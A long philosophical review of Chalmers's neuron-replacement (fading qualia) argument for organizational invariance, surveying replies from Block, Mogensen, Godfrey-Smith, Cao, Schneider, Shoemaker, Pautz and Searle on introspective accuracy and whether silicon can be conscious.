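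It is less clear why being conscious should make Joe reliable about the experiences in question. In the thirst example, he may hear the crowd and be conscious of his own thoughts, but this gives the module no information about whether the thirst is real. Consciousness would help only if having some experience enabled a person to tell what other experiences they had or lacked, which is roughly what the accuracy premise says. The obvious answer identifies a real difference between Joe and Robot but doesn't show that this difference makes Joe accurate.

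Chalmers could object to treating introspection as a kind of signaling. In the 2024 post, Schwitzgebel compares a subject whose visual circuits have been swapped to someone looking at a red tree through a device that turns its light green. The viewer's eyes work normally, and we aren't surprised that the viewer calls the tree green. But it seems natural to think that nothing can come between a person and their own pain in the way the device comes between the viewer and the tree. If so, the comparison fails and Joe's error is as strange as Chalmers says.

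But this defense of the accuracy premise weakens claim (4). Chalmers's later replies to critics allow that the experience is part of Joe's judgment. If it is, Vacchablogga points out, functional organization fixes the judgment only if it also fixes the experience, and Chalmers cannot assume that here. The more directly people know their experience, the harder it is to claim that Joe's judgment would stay the same while his experience fades.

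Chalmers can also choose which stage to call Joe, but every choice has a drawback. Early in the fading, Joe is almost as richly conscious as Dave, but his mistakes are small and not very hard to believe. Near the end, his mistakes are enormous, but he is barely conscious. Replacing the visual neurons first, as in the operation that Mogensen considers, seems to avoid this trade-off. If experience depends on local tissue, Joe is then fully conscious in every other respect and completely wrong about his vision.

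Replacing only the visual neurons might also meet Block's objection. Mogensen understands why Block calls a purely functional definition of pathology question-begging, and thinks Chalmers needs to justify his assumptions about introspection better. But Mogensen adds that something bizarre is obviously going on in Joe, and would not be surprised if somebody found a "patch". If the surgeon replaces only the visual neurons, the tissue Joe uses to introspect is alive, undamaged and working as it always has. A biologist examining it would find no fault, which makes claim (5) much easier to accept.

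If the surgeon leaves Joe's introspective tissue intact, the case matches Schwitzgebel's example, with vision in place of thirst. This keeps Joe unimpaired, but it also provides the best explanation of how he could be wrong, which is that his sound introspective system receives a misleading signal. If the surgeon replaces the introspective tissue instead, that explanation no longer applies, but the doubters will question whether Joe is introspecting. To repair the argument, Chalmers would have to show that Joe has something other than the signal to go on, and that it would change his judgments without changing his functional organization.

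### Checking introspection by introspection

Chalmers says that suitably sophisticated conscious beings can form reasonable judgments about their experiences, and he calls this one of the most salient empirical facts about experience. Vacchablogga asks how anyone could have established this. We check a thermometer by measuring the temperature in some other way. To check Dave's judgment that he is experiencing red, we need to know what he is experiencing, and our main evidence is what he judges. If we use his judgment to conclude that he is experiencing red, and then count the judgment as correct, we have assumed the reliability we meant to test. Dave seems to face the same problem when he checks his own judgment, because he has to introspect to find out what he is experiencing.

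Vacchablogga thinks some outside checks provide a little evidence about whether a person is a reliable judge of their own experience. People who kept contradicting themselves about what they had experienced at noon would have to be wrong some of the time. Someone who screamed and winced while denying any discomfort would also seem unreliable, and a person who is right about chemistry and history may deserve some general credit as a judge. But Joe and Robot would both pass these tests exactly as well as Dave. The doubters already deny that such behavior shows Robot's reports are true, so they can hardly accept it as showing that Joe's are.

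Block reports Adam Pautz's objection to the suggestion that we can know, without checking, that a clear-headed person could not be so wrong about their own experience. Chalmers allows that experience could fade unnoticed under other laws of nature, so if it cannot do so under ours, that is a contingent fact. We normally discover contingent facts by observation, and it would be strange to know this one by reflection alone.

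Defenders of a biological view need introspective reports too. In *Consciousness, accessibility, and the mesh between psychology and neuroscience*, Block asks how to find the neural basis of experience without confusing it with the machinery for reporting experience. He suggests starting with clear cases, where people are completely confident and we have no reason to doubt their authority, and identifying the kind of neural activity involved. Researchers could then look for the same activity inside specialized systems that are closed off from the rest of the mind. The first step only works if ordinary reports are at least some evidence of what people experience.

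Both sides therefore assume that ordinary introspection is accurate. Block needs only the restricted accuracy premise, because his clear cases come from people with ordinary brains. Chalmers must also assume that Joe's introspection is accurate, and he has no independent way to check this, so the circularity is a bigger problem for him.

Vacchablogga raises a different problem for the biological view. On that view, the wrong material can leave a person's reasoning intact but make their judgments about experience false. Vacchablogga asks how we know that neurons are not such a material. Natural selection could not have protected us from these mistakes, because they would make no difference to behavior, and the hypothesis that neurons cause such mistakes is not especially complicated. Silicon philosophers who had never encountered neurons could raise the same doubt about us, and point out that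 every trustworthy introspector they had met was made of silicon.

A defender can answer that experience itself is the evidence. Dave has this evidence because he sees bright red, while Robot lacks it but claims to have it. Similarly, someone who is awake may know that they are, even though dreamers often believe they are awake too. Chalmers cannot easily object, because he grants that a duplicate of him without experience is logically possible and would say everything he says, yet he still thinks he knows that he is conscious. But each person can give this answer only about their own experience. To use other people's reports, Block has to assume that their brains resemble his in whatever biological respects matter, before he knows which respects those are. Chalmers has to make a similar assumption about their organization, though organization at least affects what people do.

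Vacchablogga suggests a practical reason to accept the full accuracy premise. If rejecting it leads to skepticism about our own experience, nobody who rejects it can develop a theory of consciousness, so theorists may as well assume it. Vacchablogga adds that this would not be a good reason to rely on the premise elsewhere, such as when deciding whether to upload one's mind to a computer. Drug developers might reasonably adopt an untested assumption about how a drug works if they could not make the drug without it, but that would not make the drug safe to take. Even for theorists, the practical reason supports only the restricted premise, since nobody they study has had Joe's operation.

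## Biological views that keep experience and judgment in step

Defenders of a biological view can keep the accuracy premise and give up one of claims (2) to (5) instead. Searle's connection principle suggested a way to give up (4). Mogensen gives up (3), and some philosophers of biology would give up (2).

### The same experience or none at all

Mogensen builds on the theory that consciousness is a certain organization of neural tissue. When people are conscious of something, groups of neurons across the brain seem to synchronize and share one representation. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene calls this "a coherent brain-scale assembly", though he doesn't think it has to be made of neurons. Suppose Dave's whole experience of the basketball game, *E*, is one such pattern of brain activity, *N*, and that any different experience would be a different pattern.

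The chips pass on the signals that the neurons used to pass on, so the overall pattern stays the same from Dave to Robot. It never turns into the pattern for seeing pale uniforms and hearing a distant rumble. The material changes, and with it how clearly the pattern counts as *brain* activity. "Brain activity" is vague, like "heap", and nobody could say exactly how much of the active matter has to be neural. The pattern clearly is brain activity early in the series and clearly isn't at the end, and for a stretch in between there is no fact of the matter about whether it is.

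Since *E* is *N*, the same goes for the experience. The early systems determinately have Dave's vivid experience. In the middle of the series, it is indeterminate whether Joe has it, but he determinately has no other experience. The late systems have none. Mogensen compares this to a bronze statue of Aristotle whose admirers gradually replace the bronze with gold while keeping the shape. At some point it becomes indeterminate whether a bronze of Aristotle stands on the pedestal, but a bronze of some other philosopher never stands there.

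Joe still says that the uniforms look bright. Suppose we draw a precise line for what counts as "brain activity". If the line is lenient, Joe's pattern counts, so he has Dave's experience and is right about it. If the line is strict, Joe isn't conscious, and the accuracy premise doesn't apply to him. Either way, no conscious person is wrong about how things look.

Joe may also mistakenly insist that he is definitely conscious. Mogensen doesn't find this troubling, because anyone who thinks Robot is unconscious already accepts that Robot makes a worse mistake. Chalmers also presents the accuracy premise as a generalization from known cases, which include no agreed examples of people who are neither determinately conscious nor determinately unconscious.

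### The last legible sentence

Chalmers could reply that vivid experience still disappears suddenly. On supervaluationism, a popular theory of vagueness, a sentence is true if it comes out true wherever one draws the line. Wherever one draws it, some system is the last to have *E*, so it is true that some replacement ends the experience. It isn't true of any particular replacement, because on this theory borderline statements are neither true nor false. Epistemicists, who think that vague words have exact boundaries that we cannot discover, must say that one particular replacement ends the experience.

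Mogensen therefore also defends sudden disappearance. Suppose someone writes "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" repeatedly down a page, pressing more lightly each time, until the pencil leaves no sentence at all. The writing gets fainter, but even the last sentence still describes the socks as bright yellow. An experience might likewise go on representing bright uniforms until the brain activity that carries this content is too degraded to carry any.

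This would also explain why Joe is not mistaken before the end. When people try to attend to their experience of a blue sky, they mostly end up attending to the blue of the sky. If we learn about our experience mainly through what it represents, and Joe's experience represents just what Dave's does, then Joe is not making a large error about his experience.

The example shows that something can stop representing bright colors without first representing dull ones. It doesn't show that material matters, since one can write the same sentence in ink or chalk. Unlike the pencil marks, Joe's signals also don't get weaker. The statue is a better comparison, and it helps answer Chalmers's objection that the sudden disappearance of experience would require a brute discontinuity in the laws of nature. If *E* is identical to *N*, no further law connects them, and the step at which *E* ends is no more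 a break in nature than the step at which the statue stops being bronze.

Sebastián and Martínez proposed a different defense of sudden disappearance in 2024. As Mogensen explains it, they imagine that the vividness of experience, *H*, changes over time according to

d*H*/d*t* = *LH* + *H*³ − *H*⁵,

where *L* depends on how many neurons are active. At a critical value of *L*, losing a little more makes a vivid state unstable, and *H* falls to zero. Mogensen objects that they give no positive reason to think vividness obeys such an equation. He adds that *H* would still pass through every value on the way down, so the experience would fade after all, however quickly.

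### Replacing the visual neurons first

As with Searle's patient, a difficulty arises if the surgeon starts with vision. If experience is brain activity, it seems that Joe should then lose only the visual part of it. He would still be determinately conscious, but he would be wrong to say that he sees bright uniforms.

Mogensen answers with what he calls neural holism. On this view, the part of the pattern that encodes the headache is conscious only because it belongs to an overarching pattern of brain activity. If the whole pattern counts as brain activity, Joe has all of Dave's experience, including the colors. If it doesn't, he has none of it, not even the headache. If there is no fact of the matter about whether the whole pattern counts, there is also none about whether any part of it is conscious.

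Mogensen derives neural holism from a more familiar view, phenomenal holism. On this view, each of a person's experiences at a given moment is conscious only because it is part of one total experience. This would explain why people's experiences are unified, so that someone who sees a red shirt and hears a shout experiences both together. Chalmers accepts phenomenal holism, with some caveats. If total experiences are brain-wide patterns and particular experiences are parts of those patterns, neural holism follows.

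Neural holism doesn't imply that people who lose their sight after a stroke are unconscious, because their remaining neurons form a complete pattern of brain activity that lacks visual information. In Joe, the same neurons belong to a partly silicon pattern that includes visual information.

This distinction allows the view to count blind people as conscious, but it has strange consequences for Joe. Suppose that the visual neurons are too few for their replacement to affect whether the whole pattern is brain activity. Then the chips in Joe's visual system play a full part in an experience of bright red, which someone who thinks that seeing red requires special chemistry in the visual neurons cannot accept. Suppose instead that replacing the visual neurons is enough to make it indeterminate whether Joe is conscious. If the surgeon turned the chips off, the remaining pattern would be entirely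 neural, so Joe would become determinately conscious again, as a blind man with a headache. It is hard to believe that turning off chips in his visual system could make it determinate whether he has a headache.

### The price of the two assumptions

Mogensen's reply requires holism and either borderline cases of consciousness or a defense of sudden disappearance. Many philosophers find it intuitive that consciousness cannot have borderline cases, because either there is something it is like to be Joe or there isn't. Mogensen says that explicit arguments for this view are few and face serious challenges. Evolution led from single cells to human beings by small steps, and he finds it incredible that consciousness began at one of them. So he thinks that without borderline cases, we would have to say that everything is conscious or that nothing is.

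He also argues that assuming a sharp boundary is "close to question-begging" in this dispute. What counts as brain activity is obviously vague, so anyone who thinks consciousness is a form of brain activity has good reason to expect consciousness to be vague too.

That seems right about people who *identify* experience with brain activity. It is less clear for those who, like Searle, think brain processes *cause* experience, because a vague cause can have a sharp effect. It may be vague how much snow makes a heavy snowfall, but a branch either breaks under it or does not. Mogensen lists Searle among the philosophers who think consciousness has no borderline cases. Since Searle and Chalmers disagree about silicon, this intuition does not depend on expecting Robot to be conscious. Relying on a sharp boundary is therefore not circular, but it has the fault Jackson described, because it won't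 persuade an identity theorist.

Mogensen says that holism, by contrast, can be rejected without begging the question, and that Block, perhaps the most prominent living defender of a biological theory, favors a theory of the brain that fits better with rejecting it. Searle accepts something like holism but not borderline cases, so neither he nor Block could adopt the whole reply without changing one of his views.

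Rejecting holism doesn't automatically save the replacement argument, though. One of the main reasons to reject holism comes from theories like Lamme's, which also weaken the accuracy premise by allowing experiences that introspection misses. Chalmers would need some other reason. Mogensen mentions one that Lee proposed in 2014, but thinks his own version of holism is weak enough that Lee's objection doesn't apply.

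Mogensen's reply can matter even to a reader who isn't convinced by it. The reader who had a credence of 0.6 in claim (1) and 0.9 in claims (2) to (5) together could give the accuracy premise a credence of at most 0.5. Suppose they come to think there is a 30 percent chance that (3) fails in the way Mogensen describes. Their credence in (2) to (5) together can then be at most 0.7, and the limit on the accuracy premise rises to 2 − 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.7. They can still doubt that Robot is conscious while thinking it likely that people like Joe are never badly wrong.

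### If chips cannot do what neurons do

Godfrey-Smith (2023) grants that neuron replacement arguments have "great intuitive force", but doesn't think anyone could carry out the replacement. In *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism* (2016), he argues that the usual silicon candidates "will not do the same things" as living cells. Inside a cell, water molecules strike each larger molecule trillions of times a second, and the cell works by nudging this random motion in useful directions. A neuron's signaling is closely connected with the chemistry that keeps it alive. Neurons also change continually through their own activity, while engineers design computer parts to change as little as possible. He concludes that as chips replace the neurons, Joe must work and behave more and more differently from Dave.

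Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, makes a similar case in more physiological detail. One example is nitric oxide, which carries signals between cells by passing through their membranes. Seth explains that a silicon substitute would have to detect it in an infeasible number of places. He adds that some neurons fire partly to protect themselves from harmful by-products of their metabolism, so we can't neatly separate their signaling from their upkeep. He claims only that we shouldn't take silicon's adequacy for granted, not that these points prove it inadequate.

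If they are right, claim (2) is false, and its critics don't need to deny the accuracy premise. Joe's functioning would change along with his experience, so he might complain as his colors got duller. His case would resemble falling asleep, which Chalmers never found puzzling.

These views also don't have to deny organizational invariance, which is a conditional and doesn't imply that any isomorph is made of silicon. Cao says the argument is compatible with the principle and gives an example. The brain's grayish-pink color has nothing to do with how it works, but the laws of nature may still rule out any green collection of materials that does everything a brain does. That would not show that consciousness depends on being pink.

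The principle would then be true of silicon only vacuously, because no silicon system would have the same organization as a brain. It would still imply that two brains that differ slightly in color but work in the same way have the same experiences, but few people would dispute that. It would probably no longer apply to the water pipes or the population of China, which are even less likely than chips to reproduce what neurons do. Cao thinks functionalists can use such constraints to explain why some famous imaginary systems lack minds, since these systems could never have had the right organization. Someone who rejected organizational invariance because they could not believe that water pipes could be conscious would lose that reason.

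The replacement argument would give the principle no support, however, because it needs the half-replaced cases to be possible. If Robot were possible but Joe were not, organizational invariance would still imply that Robot is conscious, and Chalmers would need another way to show it. (He suggests some ways of amending the argument if replacing single neurons is not feasible.)

The failure of (2) also does not show that consciousness requires neurons. In *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, Pober and Schwitzgebel agree that a chip probably cannot replace a neuron and preserve all its relevant functions. But they point out that a being need not duplicate a human brain to be conscious, and argue that it would be a suspicious coincidence if, among all the sophisticated species in the universe, only those made of our materials were conscious.

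### The assumed equivalence of neurons and chips

The argument might seem circular at its first step. To describe the series, Chalmers has to assume that a chip is equivalent to the neuron it replaces, and this looks like organizational invariance applied to a single cell.

But a chip could be "equivalent" to a neuron by having the same effects on its neighbors or by making the same contribution to experience. Chalmers assumes the first when he describes the chip as performing "precisely the same local function as the neuron". He would beg the question if he also assumed the second. Instead, he supposes that replacing enough neurons takes experience away, and then tries to derive an absurd result.

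Physiologists could investigate the first kind of equivalence without any theory of consciousness, by comparing what the chip and the neuron do in the same conditions. Cao argues that the chip would fall short of the neuron, but takes no position on whether organizational invariance is true. Since one can attack the premise without first deciding whether the conclusion is true, the premise doesn't merely restate the conclusion. If chips can't do what neurons do, the argument has a false premise, which is a serious fault but not the same as begging the question.

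Seth raises a better objection to the same step. He says it is hard to learn about the actual world by "just imagining" a silicon brain that its laws forbid. Chalmers can't easily dismiss this, because he offers organizational invariance as a claim about the actual laws. He therefore has to make it credible that those laws allow Joe to exist, and the physiological evidence bears directly on whether they do.

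Not every biological view depends on this evidence. In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, Schwitzgebel suggests reading Searle as holding that a computer could match the broad capacities of a conscious animal and still be made of the wrong stuff. He places Godfrey-Smith in the other camp and thinks Block explores both positions. In *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?* (2026), Block asks whether consciousness might depend on the biological mechanisms that carry out the brain's computations, as well as on the computations themselves. The blog post *Does consciousness require biology?* reports that his main candidate is the brain's chemical signaling. If chips could do everything those mechanisms do for the rest of the brain, (2) could be true, and Block would rely on his objection that Joe's introspection is malfunctioning. If the mechanisms make a difference to,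 say, how the brain learns, (2) fails. The post suggests that the dispute may really be about which level of functioning matters, since any such mechanism will have some causal role of its own.

Chalmers could also settle for an imperfect duplicate. Godfrey-Smith argues that the chips would alter Joe's behavior at some level of detail, for instance in its timing. But a person whose replies come a few milliseconds late may still judge that the uniforms are bright red. Organizational invariance does not apply to this person, who is not an isomorph of Dave, but the accuracy premise does. If their experience has faded to pink, they are as wrong as Joe was. The failure of (2) keeps experience and judgment in step only if the differences between chips and neurons change what Joe *judges* about his experience, so that he judges the colors dull when his experience of them is dull. Nitric oxide and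 metabolism give good reasons to expect some difference between Joe and Dave, but not, so far, to expect this change in his judgments.

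## Looking for a premise both sides can accept

People who hold a biological view and people who accept organizational invariance agree that ordinary people know when they are in pain, that it is no accident that people's reports of pain tend to be true, and that simpler theories are better, other things being equal. Philosophers have tried to reach a verdict on Robot from shared beliefs like these. Such an argument works only if a convinced biological theorist can accept its premise without first changing their mind about Robot, and if accepting the premise affects what they should think about Robot or Joe.

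### Asking the patient

One could replace a patient's neurons and ask about their experience, since both sides assume that people learn about their experience by attending to it. Chalmers thinks the patient's report would be hard to dispute, although both sides predict the same report. Susan Schneider, a philosopher who takes seriously the possibility that silicon cannot support experience, turned the idea into a practical procedure in her book *Artificial You* (2019). *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness* (Udell and Schwitzgebel 2020) explains how this "chip test" works.

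Doctors temporarily suppress a small region of the subject's brain, and a chip takes over its work. The subject then introspects. If part of their experience has gone, they say so and the doctors stop. Otherwise the doctors move on to the next region, and the test succeeds if the whole brain ends up as silicon without the subject noticing any loss. Each region must be smaller than anything that the theories under consideration treat as the basis of consciousness, so that a loss would come gradually and the subject could notice it. It would take a long run of failures to show that silicon is unsuitable, since a single chip might fail because the engineers made a mistake.

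Schneider gives two reasons to doubt that silicon can support consciousness. Carbon and silicon differ chemically in ways that matter to life, so the differences might matter to consciousness too. The brain also does a lot of sophisticated processing unconsciously, such as turning a flat pattern of light into a scene with solid objects, and chips might do all their processing unconsciously.

Udell and Schwitzgebel object that anyone with these doubts should also distrust what the subject says during the test, an objection Schwitzgebel later raised against Chalmers. The test also cannot show whether organizational invariance is true. A functional isomorph will report no change on either view. If the subject instead reports that colors have gone dull, something in their head is working differently, so they are not an isomorph and invariance does not apply to them. Switching the neurons back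 on and asking the subject to remember doesn't help, because the chips will have sent the usual signals to the parts of the brain that store memories.

Schneider, however, thinks silicon will never match neurons at the smallest scale. She wants to know whether a coarser match is good enough, so she isn't trying to test invariance. Udell and Schwitzgebel agree that the test could help check whether chips preserve the brain's organization at an intermediate scale, which matters on some theories of consciousness. If people with chips that didn't respond to nitric oxide went on making all their usual judgments, it would be harder to argue, as Cao and Godfrey-Smith do, that chips cannot do what neurons do. The operation could therefore persuade someone who objects to claim (2), but not someone who accepts (2) and rejects the accuracy premise.

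Block (2002), in *The Harder Problem of Consciousness*, imagines someone connecting their own brain to that of Commander Data, the android in *Star Trek*, and having the experience of seeing through the android's eyes. Block allows that this might be some evidence that the android is conscious. But the human brain might be supplying something that experience requires and the android's brain lacks.

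### Molecules that come and go

Nobody in this debate believes that their own experience is constantly changing in large ways that they fail to notice. Chalmers worries that if experience depended on what the brain is made of, it might change in this way, because the brain's molecules change all the time and he sees no adaptive reason for anything except the brain's functions to stay constant.

A biological theorist can answer that neurons remain living cells with a metabolism even as their molecules are replaced. Chalmers is wrong to suggest that evolution would keep only functions steady. A heart stays muscular throughout life because muscle does the pumping, even if something else could have pumped as well. The brain's biological makeup likewise stays roughly constant because the brain uses it to do its work.

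Ordinary molecular changes might even make small differences to experience, and Chalmers admits that his argument leaves room for this. There may be nine shades between dark red and a slightly darker red, each indistinguishable from its neighbors, and nobody would expect a person to notice a shift from one to the next. A biological view on which small changes in living tissue have small effects on experience would not imply that healthy people fail to notice large changes in their experience.

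It is still hard to find out *which* biological properties matter. Stephen White asked how we know that creatures are conscious if their brains work like ours but their DNA is different. Block answers by imagining a virus that replaces the DNA in the cells of living adults. He thinks that if we tried this and noticed no effect on our consciousness, we could be satisfied that the DNA didn't matter.

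That sounds sensible, but it assumes that people with altered biology can tell whether their experience has changed. A skeptic could argue, as Block does about Joe, that we have no reason to expect accurate reports from people who have lost ordinary human DNA, because everyone whose introspection we have had reason to trust had it. Block therefore needs a reason to trust introspection after the DNA swap but not after the switch to silicon.

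His second suggestion might supply a premise both sides can accept. Researchers might come to understand why a certain rhythm of activity between the cortex and the thalamus (a relay station deep in the brain) is the basis of human consciousness, and then check that changing the DNA doesn't affect the rhythm. That wouldn't require trusting anyone's introspection after the swap, but nobody has this understanding yet. Without it, a biological theorist has to guess which material changes leave introspection reliable. The rule that all of them do, as long as the organization stays the same, is at least simple. Chalmers's point about molecules is therefore a problem for someone who thinks that neurons matter but can't say which of their properties matter. A theorist with independent grounds for picking out, say, metabolism can answer it.

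### Knowing that one is in pain

In "Functionalism and Qualia" (1975), Sydney Shoemaker argued that if a functional duplicate of a person could have all the same beliefs and no experience, nobody could know that they were conscious. Suppose that a state with no feeling, "ersatz pain", could do everything that pain does, including making people believe they are in pain. People would have the same belief whether they had pain or ersatz pain, so introspection could not tell them which one they had. But people do know when they are in pain, so ersatz pain must be impossible.

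Shoemaker's argument doesn't involve surgery or a half-replaced person, and its conclusion is weaker than organizational invariance. Block notes that, on Shoemaker's assumptions, a physically different duplicate would have experiences, but none of its particular experiences would be the same as ours. Block tried to rebut the argument in *Are Absent Qualia Impossible?* (1980), and Shoemaker replied in *Absent Qualia Are Impossible* (1981).

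One reason to accept Shoemaker's conclusion is that if an unfeeling state could have all of pain's effects, the feeling seems to make no difference to anything, and it is hard to see how anyone could then know about it. Block gives a good answer in his 2002 paper. Two computers could perform the same computations, one with electric currents and the other with fluid in pipes. The fluid would cause the hydraulic computer's outputs, even though the electronic computer would produce the same outputs without fluid. Similarly, pain could cause Dave to believe that he is in pain, even if something else causes the same belief in Robot.

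Block's example doesn't remove the worry that Dave cannot tell pain from ersatz pain, and so is right only by luck when he believes he is in pain. But knowledge does not usually require being able to rule out every alternative. People can know that there is a tree in front of them by looking at it, though a good enough hologram would look the same, because there are no such holograms around. Likewise, Dave can know that he is in pain as long as there are no ersatz pains around. A biological theorist can therefore agree with Shoemaker that people know their own pains, and still draw no conclusion about Joe.

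Chalmers could not insist on a much stricter standard without casting doubt on his own claim to know that he is conscious. In *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, Chalmers (2018) says that people's direct acquaintance with their experience justifies their beliefs about it, not what caused those beliefs. A biological theorist can say the same about Dave and add that Robot has no experience to be acquainted with.

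This defense would become more uncomfortable if neuron replacement became common. Suppose hospitals replaced damaged neurons with chips and sometimes forgot to tell the patients. On a biological view, some patients who were sure they had a headache would be wrong, and a brain scan would be better evidence about the headache than paying attention to it. That is hard to believe, but it is only what the accuracy premise implies about Joe, applied to oneself. Someone who has already accepted that Joe could be wrong will accept this too.

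### True reports and coincidence

People say they are conscious, and many say that consciousness is hard to explain. Chalmers calls the problem of explaining why they say so the "meta-problem" of consciousness. He thinks there is probably an explanation in terms of brain processes that doesn't mention consciousness. He then sets out an argument that this would make our intuitions about consciousness false. If something independent of consciousness explains these intuitions, they would be correct only by coincidence, and we should not believe in such a coincidence.

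Chalmers rejects the conclusion because people obviously feel pain. But one could try to use the same reasoning against a biological view. On such a view, Robot's circuits go through the same processes as Dave's brain and produce the same reports, but Robot's reports are false. Dave's reports may then seem to be true only by luck.

Biological theorists can agree that our beliefs about consciousness aren't true by luck, and Chalmers himself describes how. An explanation of why someone believes there is a table in the room might refer only to light and neurons, but the belief isn't true by coincidence if the table caused it. Similarly, an explanation of our beliefs about consciousness may describe consciousness without using the word. Chalmers points out that biological materialists can hold that consciousness is a biological process that carries out the computations behind our reports. He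 calls this kind of view "realizationism" and thinks it is the most promising one for both materialists and their opponents.

He still feels some luck is involved, because something other than consciousness might have carried out the same computations. Pautz (2020), in *Consciousness and Coincidence*, disagrees. He considers the theory that experiences are identical with certain carbon-based states, and imagines creatures very like us who evolved with silicon-based states instead. On this theory, they have only "ersatz-experiences". The fact that our reports come from carbon-based states is then just a fact about what we are made of, not a coincidence like a monkey typing a line of Shakespeare.

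Pautz adds that people who accept this theory should probably deny that carbon-based states are any better than silicon-based ones. They can say that the silicon creatures' introspective beliefs are true, because those beliefs are about ersatz-experiences. He compares the creatures to people on a planet whose rivers contain a different liquid, which they call "water". When these people say there is water in the glass, they are right, because their word refers to that liquid.

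This would make Joe much less puzzling. If he makes a mistake at all, it is like that of a traveler from Earth who arrives on that planet and calls the liquid in the glass "water". The traveler has misclassified the liquid but hasn't lost touch with reality. A biological theorist could still say that Robot is not conscious, without having to say anything incredible about Joe.

But then it would not matter much whether Robot was conscious. Searle could hardly accept that, since the patient in his silicon brain story loses everything when his consciousness disappears. Pautz doesn't accept the identity theory either. He finds it obvious that some experiences are good or bad in themselves, and thinks the theory can't account for this because a pattern of neural activity is not good or bad in itself.

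Pautz thinks dualists face a worse coincidence. Suppose that experiences are distinct from brain states, that they give people reasons to do things, and that physical processes alone cause behavior. The taste of an orange then gives someone a reason to keep eating, but their brain alone makes them do so. The laws linking brains to experience might have made oranges taste like rotten flesh, and people would still have eaten them eagerly and called them delicious. He asks why the laws fit our behavior so well. The problem is the same whether the laws link experience to neurons or only to functional organization, so Chalmers would not escape it by showing that Robot is conscious.

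There is a way to make the coincidence argument support organizational invariance a little. Suppose someone knows that at least one possible system organized like us would be conscious, but has no idea whether its material matters. If the material does matter, let *k* be the probability that neurons are among the right materials. Then

Pr(we are conscious | only organization matters) = 1,

Pr(we are conscious | material matters too) = *k*.

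If this person begins with even odds and *k* is one half, learning that we are conscious raises the probability that only organization matters to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.25), or two thirds. Nobody has to learn that they are conscious in this way, though. A theorist like Seth, who has a reason to think that living matter is especially suitable, will put *k* close to 1, so the argument will have almost no effect.

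Chalmers mentions a view that would go further, a strong version of Hedda Hassel Mørch's "phenomenal powers" view, on which only conscious states can play certain causal roles. If the roles behind our reports were among them, anything that played those roles would have to be conscious, and there would be no coincidence. This would settle the matter in Robot's favor, but a biological theorist who thinks silicon could play the roles without experience has no reason to accept the view. White (2021), in *The Hard Problem Isn't Getting Any Easier*, argues more generally that each of the main positions on consciousness can explain our reports in its own way, and that we cannot tell which explanation is correct.

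### Switching consciousness off and on

In *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, Searle suggests how scientists could begin to find out which other systems have the brain's causal powers. Neuroscientists might find that supplying some factor in the brain makes an unconscious person conscious, and that removing it makes the person unconscious again. Since the same causes have the same effects, they could then look for this factor in other creatures.

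Chalmers could accept all of this, but he would ask why the factor works. When an anesthetic makes someone unconscious, it changes both the physical state of their neurons and how those neurons affect each other. Either change could be the one that causes the loss of consciousness. Suppose researchers removed something from the brain but left its organization unchanged. The subject would talk and behave as before, so the researchers would conclude that what they removed was not important for consciousness. Researchers who rely on people's reports and behavior can therefore find only factors that affect organization.

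| | Living neurons | Silicon |
|---|---|---|
| Organization of a waking brain | Conscious (Dave) | Disputed (Robot) |
| Organization of an anesthetized brain | Unconscious | Unconscious, on either view |

Experiments on intact brains compare the two cases in the left-hand column. They can show that living neurons are not enough for consciousness without the right organization, which both sides already believe. To find out whether the organization is enough without living neurons, researchers would have to compare Dave with Robot, but nobody can tell from Robot's behavior which side is right.

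Searle once suggested to Block that the question is empirical because, if he were the machine, he would know whether he was conscious. Block answers that this doesn't make the question testable in any ordinary sense. Chalmers would presumably add that if Robot is conscious, it knows that it is and already says so.

Scientists could also look for laws of consciousness in humans and check whether they hold for machines. Block's example is that the intensity people report is proportional to the physical intensity of the stimulus raised to some power, with a different exponent for each sense. If an android's reports did not follow this law, the android might lack consciousness, or the law might only describe how human nervous systems produce consciousness. Block says we would have to settle whether the android is conscious and whether the law is limited to human nervous systems together.

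Robot would pass this test, because its organization matches Dave's neuron by neuron and so it would report the same intensities. Block's Commander Data is a much rougher copy. It shares only the causal relations familiar from common sense, such as the tendency of pain to make people moan. But the difficulty returns for any law that mentions the chemistry of neurons, since Robot is bound to break it and we would not know whether that mattered.

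Brian McLaughlin argues that we already treat material as more important than function. We are confident that babies and severely demented people who cannot move are conscious, though they function very differently from healthy adults. We would be less confident that a robot was conscious, even if it functioned just like a baby. McLaughlin concludes that if an android's physical makeup differs from ours in the relevant ways, we should deny that it is conscious.

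Block agrees that physical similarity is part of our reason for believing in other minds, but not that it is the whole reason. He also points out that function and material are hard to separate. Nineteenth-century researchers used facts about how colors look, such as that no color looks both red and green, to work out the basic structure of human color vision long before anyone had found the cells responsible. The same is true in McLaughlin's examples, such as babies. A baby's brain has much of the same internal organization as an adult's, even though babies behave differently, so our confidence that babies are conscious doesn't show whether similar organization or similar material justifies it.

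### Counting laws and counting identities

Chalmers's appeal to simplicity makes the accuracy premise more attractive to someone who shares his idea of what a theory of consciousness should look like. He uses the same kind of reasoning to close gaps in the argument about switching between red and blue. One gap is the possibility that material could affect only the parts of experience that a person isn't attending to, so that a green patch at the edge of vision turned red whenever they looked at it. He can't rule this out, but thinks it would be an arbitrary way for the world to be. A biological theorist can agree with him about that case and still disagree about what makes a theory simple.

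Pautz points out that laws connecting physical states with experiences distinct from them make a theory more complex, whereas identities do not. An identity theory that draws the line at living neurons could therefore be simpler overall than Chalmers's theory, even if its line looks more arbitrary.

Block says that scientists accept identities because they explain things that could not otherwise be explained. If water is H2O and freezing is the formation of a lattice of molecules, scientists can explain why ice floats, because the lattice is more open than the liquid and so less dense. Scientists tend not to lump very different processes together. Molten glass, for example, hardens without forming a lattice. One could define freezing as "forming a lattice *or* hardening the way glass does", but the definition would explain nothing, and strictly speaking glass does not freeze. Block thinks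 it would be just as unhelpful to identify consciousness with "this neural state or that silicon state".

Chalmers has a better option, since Dave and Robot share a single property that isn't disjunctive, their functional organization. Block objects to identifying Commander Data's consciousness with the organization it shares with us, but his objection depends on how roughly Data's organization copies ours. If psychologists discovered that pain makes sounds seem higher in pitch, an organization that includes only what people ordinarily know about pain could help explain why people in pain say "ouch" but not why they hear higher notes. Block sees no good reason to explain the two effects differently. Robot's organization would include both effects, so Robot has a stronger claim to consciousness than Data does.

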